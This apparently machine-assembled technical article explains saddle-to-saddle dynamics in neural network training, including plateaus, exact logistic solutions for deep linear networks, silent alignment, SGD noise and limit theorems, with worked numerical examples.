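# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and theories of stagewise learning in neural networks

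## Background: gradient descent, saddle points and plateaus

Some neural networks learn in a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which their error stays almost constant for a long time, drops quickly, and then stays almost constant again, sometimes several times over. The leading mathematical explanation is that each plateau occurs because training has come close to a saddle point, a setting of the network's parameters where training nearly stalls although improvement is still possible. Stagewise learning is a broader term for learning in distinct phases, whatever the cause, so saddle-to-saddle dynamics is one explanation of it. Theorists developed this explanation using very simple networks, and how far it applies to large ones, such as language models, is an open question.

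### Networks, losses and training runs

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit, or neuron, computes one of these sums. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and a feature is a property of the input that a hidden unit, or a combination of hidden units, responds to.

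The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. A training run starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time so as to lower the loss. The standard method, gradient descent, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to every weight) and moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

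Here η is the learning rate. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. Theory is still hard because of the number of weights and the way they interact.

Theorists usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its smooth limit as the step size η shrinks toward zero. In this limit, the weights θ follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L. Gradient flow leaves out the finite steps of real training and the noise from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples, so theorems about it describe an idealization.

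### Critical points and two kinds of saddle

Gradient flow does not move at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point may be a local minimum, where no nearby weights have lower loss, or a local maximum. A critical point that is neither is a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction.

How flat the loss is around a saddle depends on its curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) defines a saddle as strict if at least one eigenvalue is negative, so that the loss curves downward in some direction, and as non-strict if no eigenvalue is negative. Near a non-strict saddle, the loss falls only through third-order or higher terms, as w³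 does to the left of w = 0, and the surroundings are much flatter.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. Passing a saddle produces one, but so can a very flat region with curvatures close to zero and no critical point. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) lists such regions separately from saddles. The loss is also flat when a run has finished learning, so an observer cannot tell from a plateau alone whether more learning will follow.

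### The smallest example

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output, and no nonlinear function. The first weight is a, the second is b, and the output is abx. If the correct output is x itself, the network has to make the product ab equal to 1, and a suitable loss is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)²/2

The slopes are −b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −a(1 − ab) with respect to b. Both vanish at the origin, a = b = 0, where the loss is 1/2. For small nonzero t, the loss falls to (1 − t²)²/2 at a = b = t and rises to (1 + t²)²/2 at a = −b = t, so the origin is a saddle. The Hessian there has eigenvalues −1 and +1, so the saddle is strict. In their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) work through the same example with a general target σ in place of 1 and find eigenvalues of ±σ.

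Under gradient flow the weights obey da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab). Close to the origin ab is negligible, so each weight grows at a rate equal to the other one. Two small weights therefore grow slowly at first, and faster the larger they get. The loss changes more slowly still. Wendin and Altafini show that its rate of change is −2(a² + b²)L, which is tiny while both weights are small. The following values are for a run that starts at a = b = 0.01, at equal intervals of time:

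| Time | a and b | Product ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| 6.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

During the first interval, the weights grow tenfold while the loss falls by only 2 percent. This period is the plateau. Nearly all of the learning happens in the next interval or so. Starting ten times closer to the origin lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units, because the weights need that long to grow by another factor of ten, but the loss then drops as quickly as before. The time training takes to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle is called the escape time. The next section gives the exact formula for the full curve when it covers linear networks.

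The weights also change direction during the plateau. Near the origin, the sum a + b grows while the difference a − b shrinks, so a run that starts at a = 0.01 and b = −0.005 has turned toward the useful direction a = b by time 2.3. Both weights are then near 0.025, and the loss has fallen by only about a tenth of a percent. Theorists call this kind of early phase silent alignment.

Gradient descent that starts exactly on the line a = −b converges to the origin and never escapes. A random start has zero probability of landing on that line. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved a general version in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, showing that with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent from a random start converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero. The theorem doesn't bound how long escape takes, a caveat that *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank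 Matrix Factorization* (2018) also notes. A run can therefore spend a long time near a saddle before leaving it, and this delay appears as a plateau.

### Why a third weight makes the wait longer

With one more layer, the loss is (1 − abc)²/2. The origin is still a saddle, but every second derivative there is now zero. Proposition 36 of *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) states that, in networks without nonlinear functions, the all-zero point is a strict saddle with two layers and a non-strict one with three or more. Each weight now grows at a rate set by the product of the other two, which is 0.0001 when all three start at 0.01. The product abc takes about 99 units of time to reach one half, compared with 4.6 for ab with two layers.

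Achour and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small experiment. They trained a five-layer linear network on random input-output pairs with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, starting at a distance from a saddle of about 10 percent of the saddle's size. The loss fell almost at once near a strict saddle, but near a non-strict one it usually stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data. Someone who stopped training on that plateau could have mistaken the point for a minimum.

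Whether an ordinary training run encounters non-strict saddles depends on its initial weights. Wendin and Altafini argue that a deep linear network starting from small random weights generically passes close to one non-strict saddle after another, though they also give starting points for which this fails. Achour and colleagues reinterpret an earlier proof to show that sufficiently wide linear networks encounter no non-strict saddles if the initial weights have a standard size.

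### Many inputs and outputs: the singular value decomposition

With several inputs and outputs, the network must learn a matrix instead of the number 1. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength. A piece's output is its output pattern, scaled by its strength and by how much of the input pattern is present. In a task that links living things to their properties, for example, the strongest piece might connect the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots. A weaker piece might connect the contrast between birds and fish with the contrast between wings and fins. A mode is one of these pieces of the matrix the network must learn, its singular value is its strength, and the rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength.

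The decomposition splits the big problem into many copies of the small one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights have a suitable form, each mode has its own pair of numbers a and b. A mode of strength s then contributes (s − ab)²/2 to the loss, up to a constant factor, and the modes do not interact.

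Suppose there are two modes, of strengths 3 and 1. The loss starts near 5. Near the origin, the weights of the stronger mode grow three times as fast, so the network fits that mode first and the loss drops to about 0.5. The second pair of weights is still close to zero, so the network is now near a new saddle, with only the stronger mode fitted. After another plateau, the loss drops again as the network fits the weaker mode. This is the simplest form of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proposes it as the reason training from very small weights gets stuck at plateaus.

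### Initialization scale and the lazy and rich regimes

Every run so far has started near zero. The typical size of the weights at the start is called the initialization scale, and a large one can remove the plateau. In the two-weight example, the loss at a = 10, b = 0 is 1/2, the same as at the origin. But a² + b² is now 100, so the loss falls by 99 percent within 0.023 units of time. By the end of training, b has moved from 0 to 0.1 and a has moved from 10 to 10.0005. The network has learned almost entirely by changing the output weight, and the hidden unit computes almost the same function as before training.

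In large networks this is the lazy regime: the features barely change, and the network behaves like a fixed-kernel method, which predicts using an unchanging measure of similarity between inputs. In the rich regime, the features change. Simon and colleagues illustrate both regimes by reproducing a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. They vary a single multiplier on the output. When the multiplier is 0.1, the hidden weights grow considerably and cluster around the smaller network's three directions. When it is 30, the hidden weights hardly move, but the loss still falls.

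The lazy and rich regimes are two ends of a scale. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single "richness" setting for wide networks that runs from one end to the other. Small initial weights generally favour the rich end, but according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a network with small weights can still train lazily when the size of the weights differs enough between layers. *Get rich quick* (2024) adds that in nonlinear networks such an imbalance can push training toward either end.

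### Four things that "stage" can mean

Someone who reports that a network learned in stages may mean that the weights passed near a saddle, that the loss dropped suddenly, or that the network suddenly acquired a feature or began performing a new computation. These events are hard to tell apart in the run from a = b = 0.01 because they all happen together. In other settings, some can easily occur without the others.

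In the lazy runs above, the loss drops quickly and the network learns no new features. A network can also learn features while its loss drops quickly, without first passing near a saddle. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) started linear networks from large weights whose rank already matched the task. The loss fell exponentially from the start, with no plateau, and the network still reached the low-rank solution that counts as feature learning in this setting. A smooth exponential loss curve is therefore not reliable evidence of lazy training, though it is often read that way.

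A single drop in the loss can also reflect several features being learned at once. When Zhang and colleagues gave three modes equal strength, their linear network learned all three in one drop after the initial plateau. Conversely, they found that at intermediate initialization scales the network still learned roughly in order of complexity, even though the plateaus between gains had faded.

A network can also learn a feature without visibly changing the loss. If a task has modes of strength 10 and 0.1, they contribute 50 and 0.005 to the initial loss. Like any other mode, the weaker one stays near zero for a long time and then rises comparatively quickly, but this lowers the total loss by only one part in ten thousand of its initial value.

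The gap between features and computations is harder to define because there is no agreed way to count computations. A linear network that gains a second mode has a new feature, but it still only multiplies its input by a matrix. A better candidate for a new computation is an induction head, a circuit in transformer language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) models the circuit's formation as learning a product of three vectors, each representing one part of the circuit. The paper proves that the all-zero point is a saddle, which explains the long plateau before the circuit forms.

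In the three-weight example, suppose a has reached 1 while b and c are still at 0.01. One part is complete, but the output is still almost zero, so the network has a feature without the computation that will use it. The remaining wait has nevertheless fallen from about 99 units to fewer than 5. A computation can therefore appear abruptly even when its parts formed at quite different times.

### Discrete steps and detectable steps

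A discrete step is a change that takes much less time than the wait before the next one, so discreteness is a matter of degree. With modes of strengths 3 and 1 and all weights starting at 0.01, the stronger mode rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final value in about 0.7 units of time, and the pause before the weaker one reaches 10 percent lasts about 1.4. The pause is only about twice as long as the rise, so the step hardly counts as discrete. If the same network learns the same data from weights that start at 0.0001, the rise still takes 0.7 units but the pause lasts about 4.5, which is long enough to call the step discrete.

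A detectable step is a discrete step that is visible in a stated measurement, such as the total loss, the loss on a subset of the data, or the rank of the weights. The measurement has to be stated because a step can be visible in one and not another. The mode of strength 0.1 above, for example, is invisible in the total loss but obvious in a plot of that mode alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a loss curve might also reveal something about what the network is computing. If the critical points they describe are the only ones, which they leave open, then at every plateau the network is computing something a narrower network could compute.

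People who inspect a network during training, for instance to catch an unwanted ability early, can study only some of its checkpoints closely and have to choose which ones. If the network gained new structure in discrete steps visible in the loss curve, one inspection per plateau would be enough. But that schedule could miss structure that builds up gradually, arrives several pieces at a time, or leaves the curve unchanged.

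## Exact solutions for linear networks

In a deep linear network, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and does nothing else. With L layers, the output is

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The product of several matrices is another matrix, so a deep linear network cannot compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't. Theorists study it because they can solve its training dynamics exactly, which gives them formulas for how long each plateau in the loss lasts and how quickly each drop happens.

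Training is nonlinear even though the output is linear, because gradient descent adjusts the separate matrices and not their product. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let M be the matrix the network has to learn. For two layers and a squared-error loss, gradient flow is then

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix. Each layer changes at a rate that depends on the other layer, and multiplying out the brackets gives terms with three weights in them. A single layer W obeys the much simpler equation dW/dt = M − W, which is linear.

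Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compared linear networks with one and two layers. When the inputs are whitened and a single layer starts from zero, a mode of strength s grows as s(1 − e^(−t)). Every mode is half learned at t = 0.69, whatever its strength, and there is no plateau. Adding a second layer produces plateaus and makes the network learn some modes before others, although the data and the set of functions it can compute stay the same. If the inputs are not whitened, a single layer also learns some directions before others, but each still follows an exponential curve with no initial plateau.

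### Where the saddles are

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that every critical point of a two-layer linear network's squared error is either a global minimum or a saddle. Zhang and colleagues combine this result with a 2016 paper by Kenji Kawaguchi on deeper networks to argue that the best solution of a narrow linear network always becomes a saddle in a wider network that could reach a lower error.

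Baldi and Hornik also worked out what the network computes at each critical point. With whitened inputs and modes of different strengths, it fits some subset of the modes perfectly and ignores the rest. Three modes of strengths 4, 2 and 1 have eight subsets, and since a missing mode of strength s costs s²/2, the loss at each is easy to calculate:

| Modes fitted | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 10.5 |
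| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 0 |

All of these points except the last are saddles if the hidden layer has at least three units. With only two, the network cannot fit all three modes, and the point that fits modes 4 and 2 becomes the global minimum.

A run from small weights passes near only three of the seven saddles: the one with no modes, the one with mode 4, and the one with modes 4 and 2. Baldi and Hornik's theorem therefore identifies the possible plateaus, but finding out which ones occur, in what order, and for how long requires analyzing the training dynamics.

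### The equation for one mode

Saxe and colleagues supplied that analysis in their 2013 paper. They assumed that the weights are aligned with the modes, meaning that no path through the hidden layer mixes two modes. Aligned weights stay aligned under gradient flow, so each mode keeps its own pair of equations:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

These are the equations of the two-weight example, with s in place of 1. The product w = ab is the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far, and it changes at the rate

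dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w)

The other assumption is balance, which means that the two layers carry equal weight, a = b. Gradient flow preserves this too, because a² − b² never changes. With a = b, the sum a² + b² equals 2w, which leaves an equation in w alone:

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

Growth is slow at the start because w is small, and slow at the end because s − w is small. The solution is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes a population growing toward a fixed limit:

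w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w(0) − 1)e^(−2st))

The formula is easiest to understand through the ratio w/(s − w), which compares the part of the mode already learned with the part still missing. This ratio grows exponentially at the rate 2s throughout training, including during the plateau. The plateau ends when the mode has become large enough to reduce the loss noticeably, not because a new process begins.

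In simulations that started from small random weights, which are neither exactly aligned nor exactly balanced, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula described the learning curves accurately. Large imbalances are another matter. If a² − b² = c, the equation becomes

dw/dt = √(c² + 4w²) × (s − w)

When c is much larger than s, the square root hardly changes during training, so every mode follows the single-layer exponential curve, sped up by a factor of |c|. The lazy run that started from a = 10 and b = 0 was an example, with c = 100. A plateau appears only when both w and c start small.

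### A worked example with three modes

In this example, the modes again have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and each starts at w(0) = 10⁻⁶, so each weight starts at 0.001. The numbers were calculated from the logistic formula and do not come from a paper.

A mode is half learned when the ratio w/(s − w) reaches 1, which happens at time ln(s/w(0) − 1)/(2s). The mode grows from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength as the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(9)/s, or about 2.2/s. This duration doesn't depend on the starting value w(0), which only affects how long the mode takes to begin its rise.

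| Strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | Rise time (10% to 90%) | Share of initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 76% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 5% |

With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time corresponds to about 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so the run takes roughly 8,000 steps. The loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5, then to zero, with each drop slower than the one before.

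All three steps are visible, but they are not well separated. The strongest mode takes 0.55 units to rise, and the next mode starts rising 0.9 units after the first rise ends. Making w(0) ten times smaller lengthens this pause by only 0.3 units, because the pause depends on the logarithm of w(0). A pause ten times as long as the rise would require a w(0) of about 10⁻²², or individual weights of about 10⁻¹¹.

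### When two steps merge

The same formula shows when two modes of strengths s₁ > s₂ produce two steps and when they produce one. If the strengths are not far from 1, ln(s/w(0)) is close to ln(1/w(0)), and the gap between the two half-learning times is about

½ ln(1/w(0)) × (1/s₂ − 1/s₁)

The weaker mode takes 2.2/s₂ to rise. A reasonable test for separate steps is that the gap should be longer than this rise. Multiplying both sides by 2s₂ gives

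ln(1/w(0)) × (1 − s₂/s₁) > 4.4

This condition is a rough rule, also obtained by direct calculation, for when the steps are distinguishable, and the pause can still be short when it holds.

Modes with strengths of 4 and 2 pass the test at w(0) = 10⁻⁶, where the left side is 6.9, but fail at w(0) = 0.01, where it is only 2.3. At the larger w(0), the weaker mode reaches 10 percent when the stronger one is barely past half, and the two rises merge into a single drop in the loss. Strengths of 1 and 0.9 are much harder to separate. The bracket is 0.1, so ln(1/w(0)) has to exceed 44, which means w(0) can be at most about 10⁻¹⁹. Because the bracket is always less than 1, modes with strengths near 1 cannot pass the test if w(0) is above about 0.012.

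Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that contains the same expression but doesn't assume that the weights start out aligned. They consider random weights of typical size ε near the origin, where the equations are approximately linear. By the time the weights along the strongest mode have grown to about 1, those along the next mode are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001, this is 0.03 when the strengths s₁ and s₂ are 4 and 2, but 0.5 when they are 1 and 0.9. In the second case, the weaker mode has already grown substantially by the time the stronger one is learned, so the network never gets close to the saddle between them.

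If two modes start at equal values, the stronger one stays ahead of the weaker one throughout the rise, even when their learning steps merge. Learning strong features before weak ones is therefore not evidence that a network learned them in separate steps.

### More layers

With L balanced layers, each layer's weight for a mode is the L-th root of w. Repeating the derivation gives the general form that Saxe and colleagues also found:

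dw/dt = L w^(2 − 2/L) (s − w)

This is the exponential case for L = 1 and the logistic case for L = 2. With three or more layers, the power of w is greater than 1, and the wait increases as a power of 1/w(0) instead of as its logarithm. For three layers, the wait is roughly 1/s divided by the initial size of a single weight.

This makes the steps far more discrete. Suppose a three-layer network has modes of strengths 4, 2 and 1, all starting at w(0) = 10⁻⁶, so that each weight starts at 0.01. Integrating the equation gives half-learning times of about 25, 50 and 99, with rise times of 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. The pause after the strongest mode's rise is about 75 times as long as the rise, compared with less than twice as long in the two-layer network. Even modes of strengths 1 and 0.9 separate easily, with half-learning times of 99 and 110 and a rise time of 2.3 for the slower mode. A two-layer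 network would need a w(0) some thirteen orders of magnitude smaller to separate the same pair at all.

How discrete learning looks depends on depth, initialization scale and the ratios between mode strengths. A deep linear network with small initial weights and widely spaced mode strengths learns in clear steps, while a two-layer linear network with moderate initial weights and closely spaced mode strengths can learn the same number of features in one smooth drop in the loss.

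### Broad categories before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues used the fact that the strengths come from the data to propose an explanation for a pattern in child development. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Their knowledge can also change little for long periods and then reorganize rapidly. The paper models this with a two-layer linear network that takes an item, such as a canary, as input and learns to output its properties.

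In such data, a broad distinction usually has a larger singular value than a fine one because it accounts for more of the items and properties. In a slightly enlarged version of the paper's own example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals, respectively). Direct calculation gives a singular value of √7, or about 2.6, for the mode representing what all four items have in common. The mode for animals versus plants has a singular value of √3, or about 1.7, and the modes for canary versus salmon and oak versus rose each have a singular value of 1.

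Starting from w(0) = 10⁻⁶, the network is halfway through learning these modes at times 2.8, 4.1 and 6.9. It learns the last two modes together, so it learns the four features in only three steps.

The network also makes mistakes between steps. Once it has learned only what the four items share, it gives the average output for every item, including a value of 0.25 for whether a salmon can fly. After it learns to tell animals from plants, it gives the salmon the average output for animals, and the value rises to 0.5. The value returns to zero only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. The total loss falls throughout, but the error on this property increases twice before it falls. Saxe and colleagues call such errors semantic illusions and compare them to the false beliefs that children can hold firmly while their learning appears to have stalled.

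Even neatly hierarchical data may not produce distinct steps. If each of the four items has ten properties of its own instead of one, the animal–plant mode has strength √12 and the two fine modes have strength √10. The network still learns the broad distinction first, but w(0) would have to be around 10⁻²² to separate the steps. The theory therefore accounts better for the order in which children learn than for the abruptness of the changes, which depends on an initialization scale that nobody can measure in a child.

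The comparison with development is also only qualitative. Saxe and colleagues compare the linear network's internal representations with those of a nonlinear network from earlier work. In both, animals separate from plants before the finer groups form. This similarity suggests that the mechanism can also operate in nonlinear networks, but it does not show that the same equation governs both.

Each mode appears earlier in the hidden layer than in the output. In the exact solution, the distance between two groups in the hidden layer grows as √w, where w is the mode's strength in the output. When w reaches 1 percent of its final value, the distance has already reached 10 percent of its own. Someone who records hidden activity could therefore notice a new distinction while the loss is still on its plateau.

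### Silent alignment in finite networks

The mode equation assumes aligned weights, which random initialization almost never provides, so the weights must align before the equation applies. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this early phase "silent alignment" in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021). They studied it in linear networks by tracking the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another.

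*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) later described the phase with an exact solution. The network has whitened inputs and a hidden layer narrower than its input. The output layer starts at zero, and the first layer starts with small random weights whose columns are perpendicular and equal in length. The layers start unbalanced, but the imbalance has a simple form that keeps the equations solvable.

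While all the weights are small, the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to M, and the equations become linear. The network's output along a mode of strength s then grows roughly as e^(2st), so the ratio of the strongest mode to the next grows roughly as e^(2(s₁ − s₂)t). Directions depend only on such ratios, so they can settle while the output is still close to zero. Shrinking the initial weights delays the drop in the loss but not the alignment.

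Martin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small initial weights, the squared distance between the network's k leading directions and the k strongest modes shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t), up to a constant. For strengths of 4 and 2, this factor falls about 55-fold per unit of time. With w(0) = 10⁻⁶, the stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.9, when the factor is about 0.0005. For strengths of 1 and 0.9, the stronger mode is half learned at t = 6.9, when the factor is still 0.25. The assumption of aligned weights is therefore safer for well-separated modes than for modes of similar strength, whose steps merge anyway.

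Simulations with 500 inputs were consistent with this account. As Martin and colleagues reduced the initialization scale, the alignment error curves converged to a single curve, while the loss began to fall later and later. They conclude that the loss is a poor indicator of when feature learning happens.

The turning is gradual, with an error that decays roughly exponentially, so silent alignment changes the network's features without a discrete step. It doesn't occur when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, because the same kind of initialization then points along the right directions from the start. Varre and colleagues showed in 2023 that these directions stay fixed throughout training. Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to occur without whitened inputs as well, because the terms that contain the input correlations are negligible while the weights are small. Their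 proofs still rely on whitening because the exact solution requires it.

### Noise from small batches

Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose small random batches of examples add noise that gradient flow leaves out. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether this noise disrupts the sequence of saddles. They modeled SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to gradient flow at every moment. The size of the noise depends on the current weights, as in SGD.

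With aligned and balanced weights, the modes again separate into independent equations, each with its own noise. For two layers and error-free training labels, the variance of the noise along a mode is

D = 8 (η/B) w² (s − w)²

per unit of time, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The noise is negligible while the mode is small, because the output then barely responds to the weights. It vanishes again once the mode is learned and no error remains. Apart from a constant, √D is w(s − w), which is also the noise-free speed of the mode. A mode is noisiest exactly when it is growing fastest.

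Corlouer and colleagues suggest that the noise along a mode can predict when the mode will be fully learned, because the noise peaks beforehand. In their formula, the peak occurs when the mode reaches 50 percent of its final strength for two layers and 60 percent for four, which is in the middle of the drop rather than on the plateau before it. Computing this noise also requires knowing the mode's input and output patterns, which an experimenter knows for an artificial task but not for an unfamiliar one. For two layers, the formula has no peak if the standard deviation of the label noise exceeds half the mode's strength.

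In simulations, SGD kept the order of learning and the plateaus. A six-layer network learned five modes from strongest to weakest under both full gradient descent and SGD, but more slowly under SGD. The continuous equation does not capture the size of this slowdown well. In one comparison, actual SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation took about 30. The model therefore supports the claim about order much better than it supports any prediction of how long a plateau will last under SGD.

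Corlouer and colleagues also ran experiments without exact alignment and balance. Most used two- or four-layer networks of 12-by-12 matrices, with small random Gaussian initial weights and a target whose modes had strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The parts of the network's output that mix different modes stayed small for most of training, but a few peaked while the network was learning a mode. The largest mixed the two strongest modes, and the second-strongest mode was already growing visibly while the network was learning the strongest.

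The imbalance relative to the size of the weights fell during training, but it stayed far above that of a run that started balanced. Nearly all of the fall came from growth in the weights. The absolute imbalance hardly changed, as expected under gradient flow, which conserves it. Despite both departures from the assumptions, the measured noise along each mode followed a curve similar to the theoretical one, and its maximum was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, as the formula predicts. The noise curve had a similar shape in a network with hidden layers twice as wide as its input.

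These experiments kept the inputs whitened. Corlouer and colleagues think this condition could probably be weakened, so that the input correlations and the input–output correlations only need to share the same directions. Real data may not meet even this weaker condition. When they don't, learning one mode changes the error on others, and the one-mode equation no longer applies exactly.

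## What is proved when the initial weights shrink to zero

Limit theorems describe the path that training approaches as the initial weights shrink toward zero. They usually don't require the whitened inputs and initially aligned weights that exact solutions for linear networks need, and they cover much more general data. However, few of them show how small the initial weights must be in an actual run for the limit to describe it.

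### Three ranges of initial variance

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, by Arthur Jacot and colleagues, considers a linear network with L layers and hidden layers of width w. The loss can be almost any smooth convex function of the matrix the network computes. For example, it can be squared error with correlated inputs, or the loss for matrix completion, where the network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest.

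Each initial weight is a random Gaussian number with variance w^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. Jacot and colleagues prove how far the starting point lies from the nearest saddle and from the nearest global minimum as the width grows:

| γ | Distance to nearest saddle | Distance to nearest global minimum | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/L up to 1 | grows as w^((1−γ)/2) | shrinks as w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2) | lazy |
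| exactly 1 | roughly constant | roughly constant | mean-field |
| above 1 | shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2) | roughly constant | saddle-to-saddle |

Ignoring constant factors, a four-layer network of width 10,000 starts about 3 units from the nearest saddle and 0.03 from a global minimum when γ = 3/4. When γ = 2, it starts about 0.01 from the nearest saddle and 1 from a global minimum.

The nearest saddle may not be the origin. The gradient for any layer contains the product of all the other layers, so in a network with three or more layers, every gradient vanishes when just the first and last layers are zero. Those two layers together have a typical length of w^((1−γ)/2), which matches the distance in the theorem. A network with γ between 1 and 2 can therefore start close to a saddle even though its middle layers are far from zero.

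The theorem describes only the starting point of training. For γ below 1, earlier work on the lazy regime shows what happens next: if the loss is strictly convex, it falls exponentially, without a plateau. For γ above 1, Jacot and colleagues relied on simulations and a conjecture. They trained four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000. As the width grew, the plateaus disappeared for γ below 1 and lengthened for γ above 1. At γ = 1, the plateaus were about the same length at widths 100 and 1,000.

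The regimes also differ in what the network finally learns. In a 2021 matrix-completion experiment, Jacot and colleagues gave networks 20 percent of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1. In the lazy regime, the networks ended with matrices of almost full rank, and their error on the hidden entries was about the same as, or worse than, the error from guessing zero everywhere. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, the error approached zero. This is good evidence that small initial weights favour low-rank solutions, but weak evidence for a sequence of saddles, because a target of rank 1 needs only one step. More direct evidence for the sequence comes from a second run, in which a four-layer network with γ = 2 showed three plateaus while fitting a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3.

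### The first step away from the origin

To follow training beyond the start, Jacot and colleagues fix the width, multiply a random Gaussian starting point by a number α, and let α go to zero. At any fixed time the limit is uninteresting, since the network is still at the origin. They therefore measure time from the moment when the weights reach a fixed small size. The wait until that moment, the escape time, grows as log(1/α) with two layers and as α^(−(L−2)) with more. Without constant factors, this gives:

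| α | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Their main theorem describes how the network leaves the saddle at zero. If the gradient of the cost at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value, then as α shrinks, the path converges to one that a network with only one unit per hidden layer could follow. The wide network's weights are those of the narrow network, spread over its hidden units by a rotation. Its effective width is therefore 1 throughout the first drop in the loss. The path ends at a critical point where the product of the layers has rank 1. If the hidden layers are wide enough and no rank-1 matrix minimizes the cost, this point is the next saddle.

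The theorem holds with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers, but only with probability at least 1/2 for deeper ones. The hard part is ruling out runs that settle at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. A bound of 1/2 can come from a symmetry argument. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a run that starts below the loss at the origin cannot end there. Near the origin, reversing the sign of the first layer turns a start slightly above that loss into one slightly below it, so about half of all small random starts cannot end at the origin. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

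Ties between modes are an exception. Zhang and colleagues' network with three equally strong modes learned all three in its first drop in loss, which a single unit could not have done.

### The later saddles

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that this process repeats at each saddle. The network leaves the second saddle along a path that a width-2 network could follow, reaches a critical point of that narrower network, leaves along a path that a width-3 network could follow, and continues until it reaches a global minimum. With some costs, such as cross-entropy, the weights may grow forever instead. If the conjecture is right, each plateau corresponds to one saddle and each drop adds one unit of effective width.

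They name two gaps in a possible proof. One concerns the direction from which training approaches a saddle. At the origin, the Gaussian starting point has some component along the fastest way out, with probability 1. At the next saddle, earlier training determines the position of the weights, and nothing guarantees such a component. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this problem, but the theorem would then apply to a different training method.

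The other gap affects networks with three or more layers. At the origin, all derivatives of the loss below order L vanish, so the loss has a simple form there. At the rank-one saddle, the loss curves upward in the directions the network has already learned but is still extremely flat in the directions along which it can escape. The proof for the origin doesn't cover this combination of curved and flat directions.

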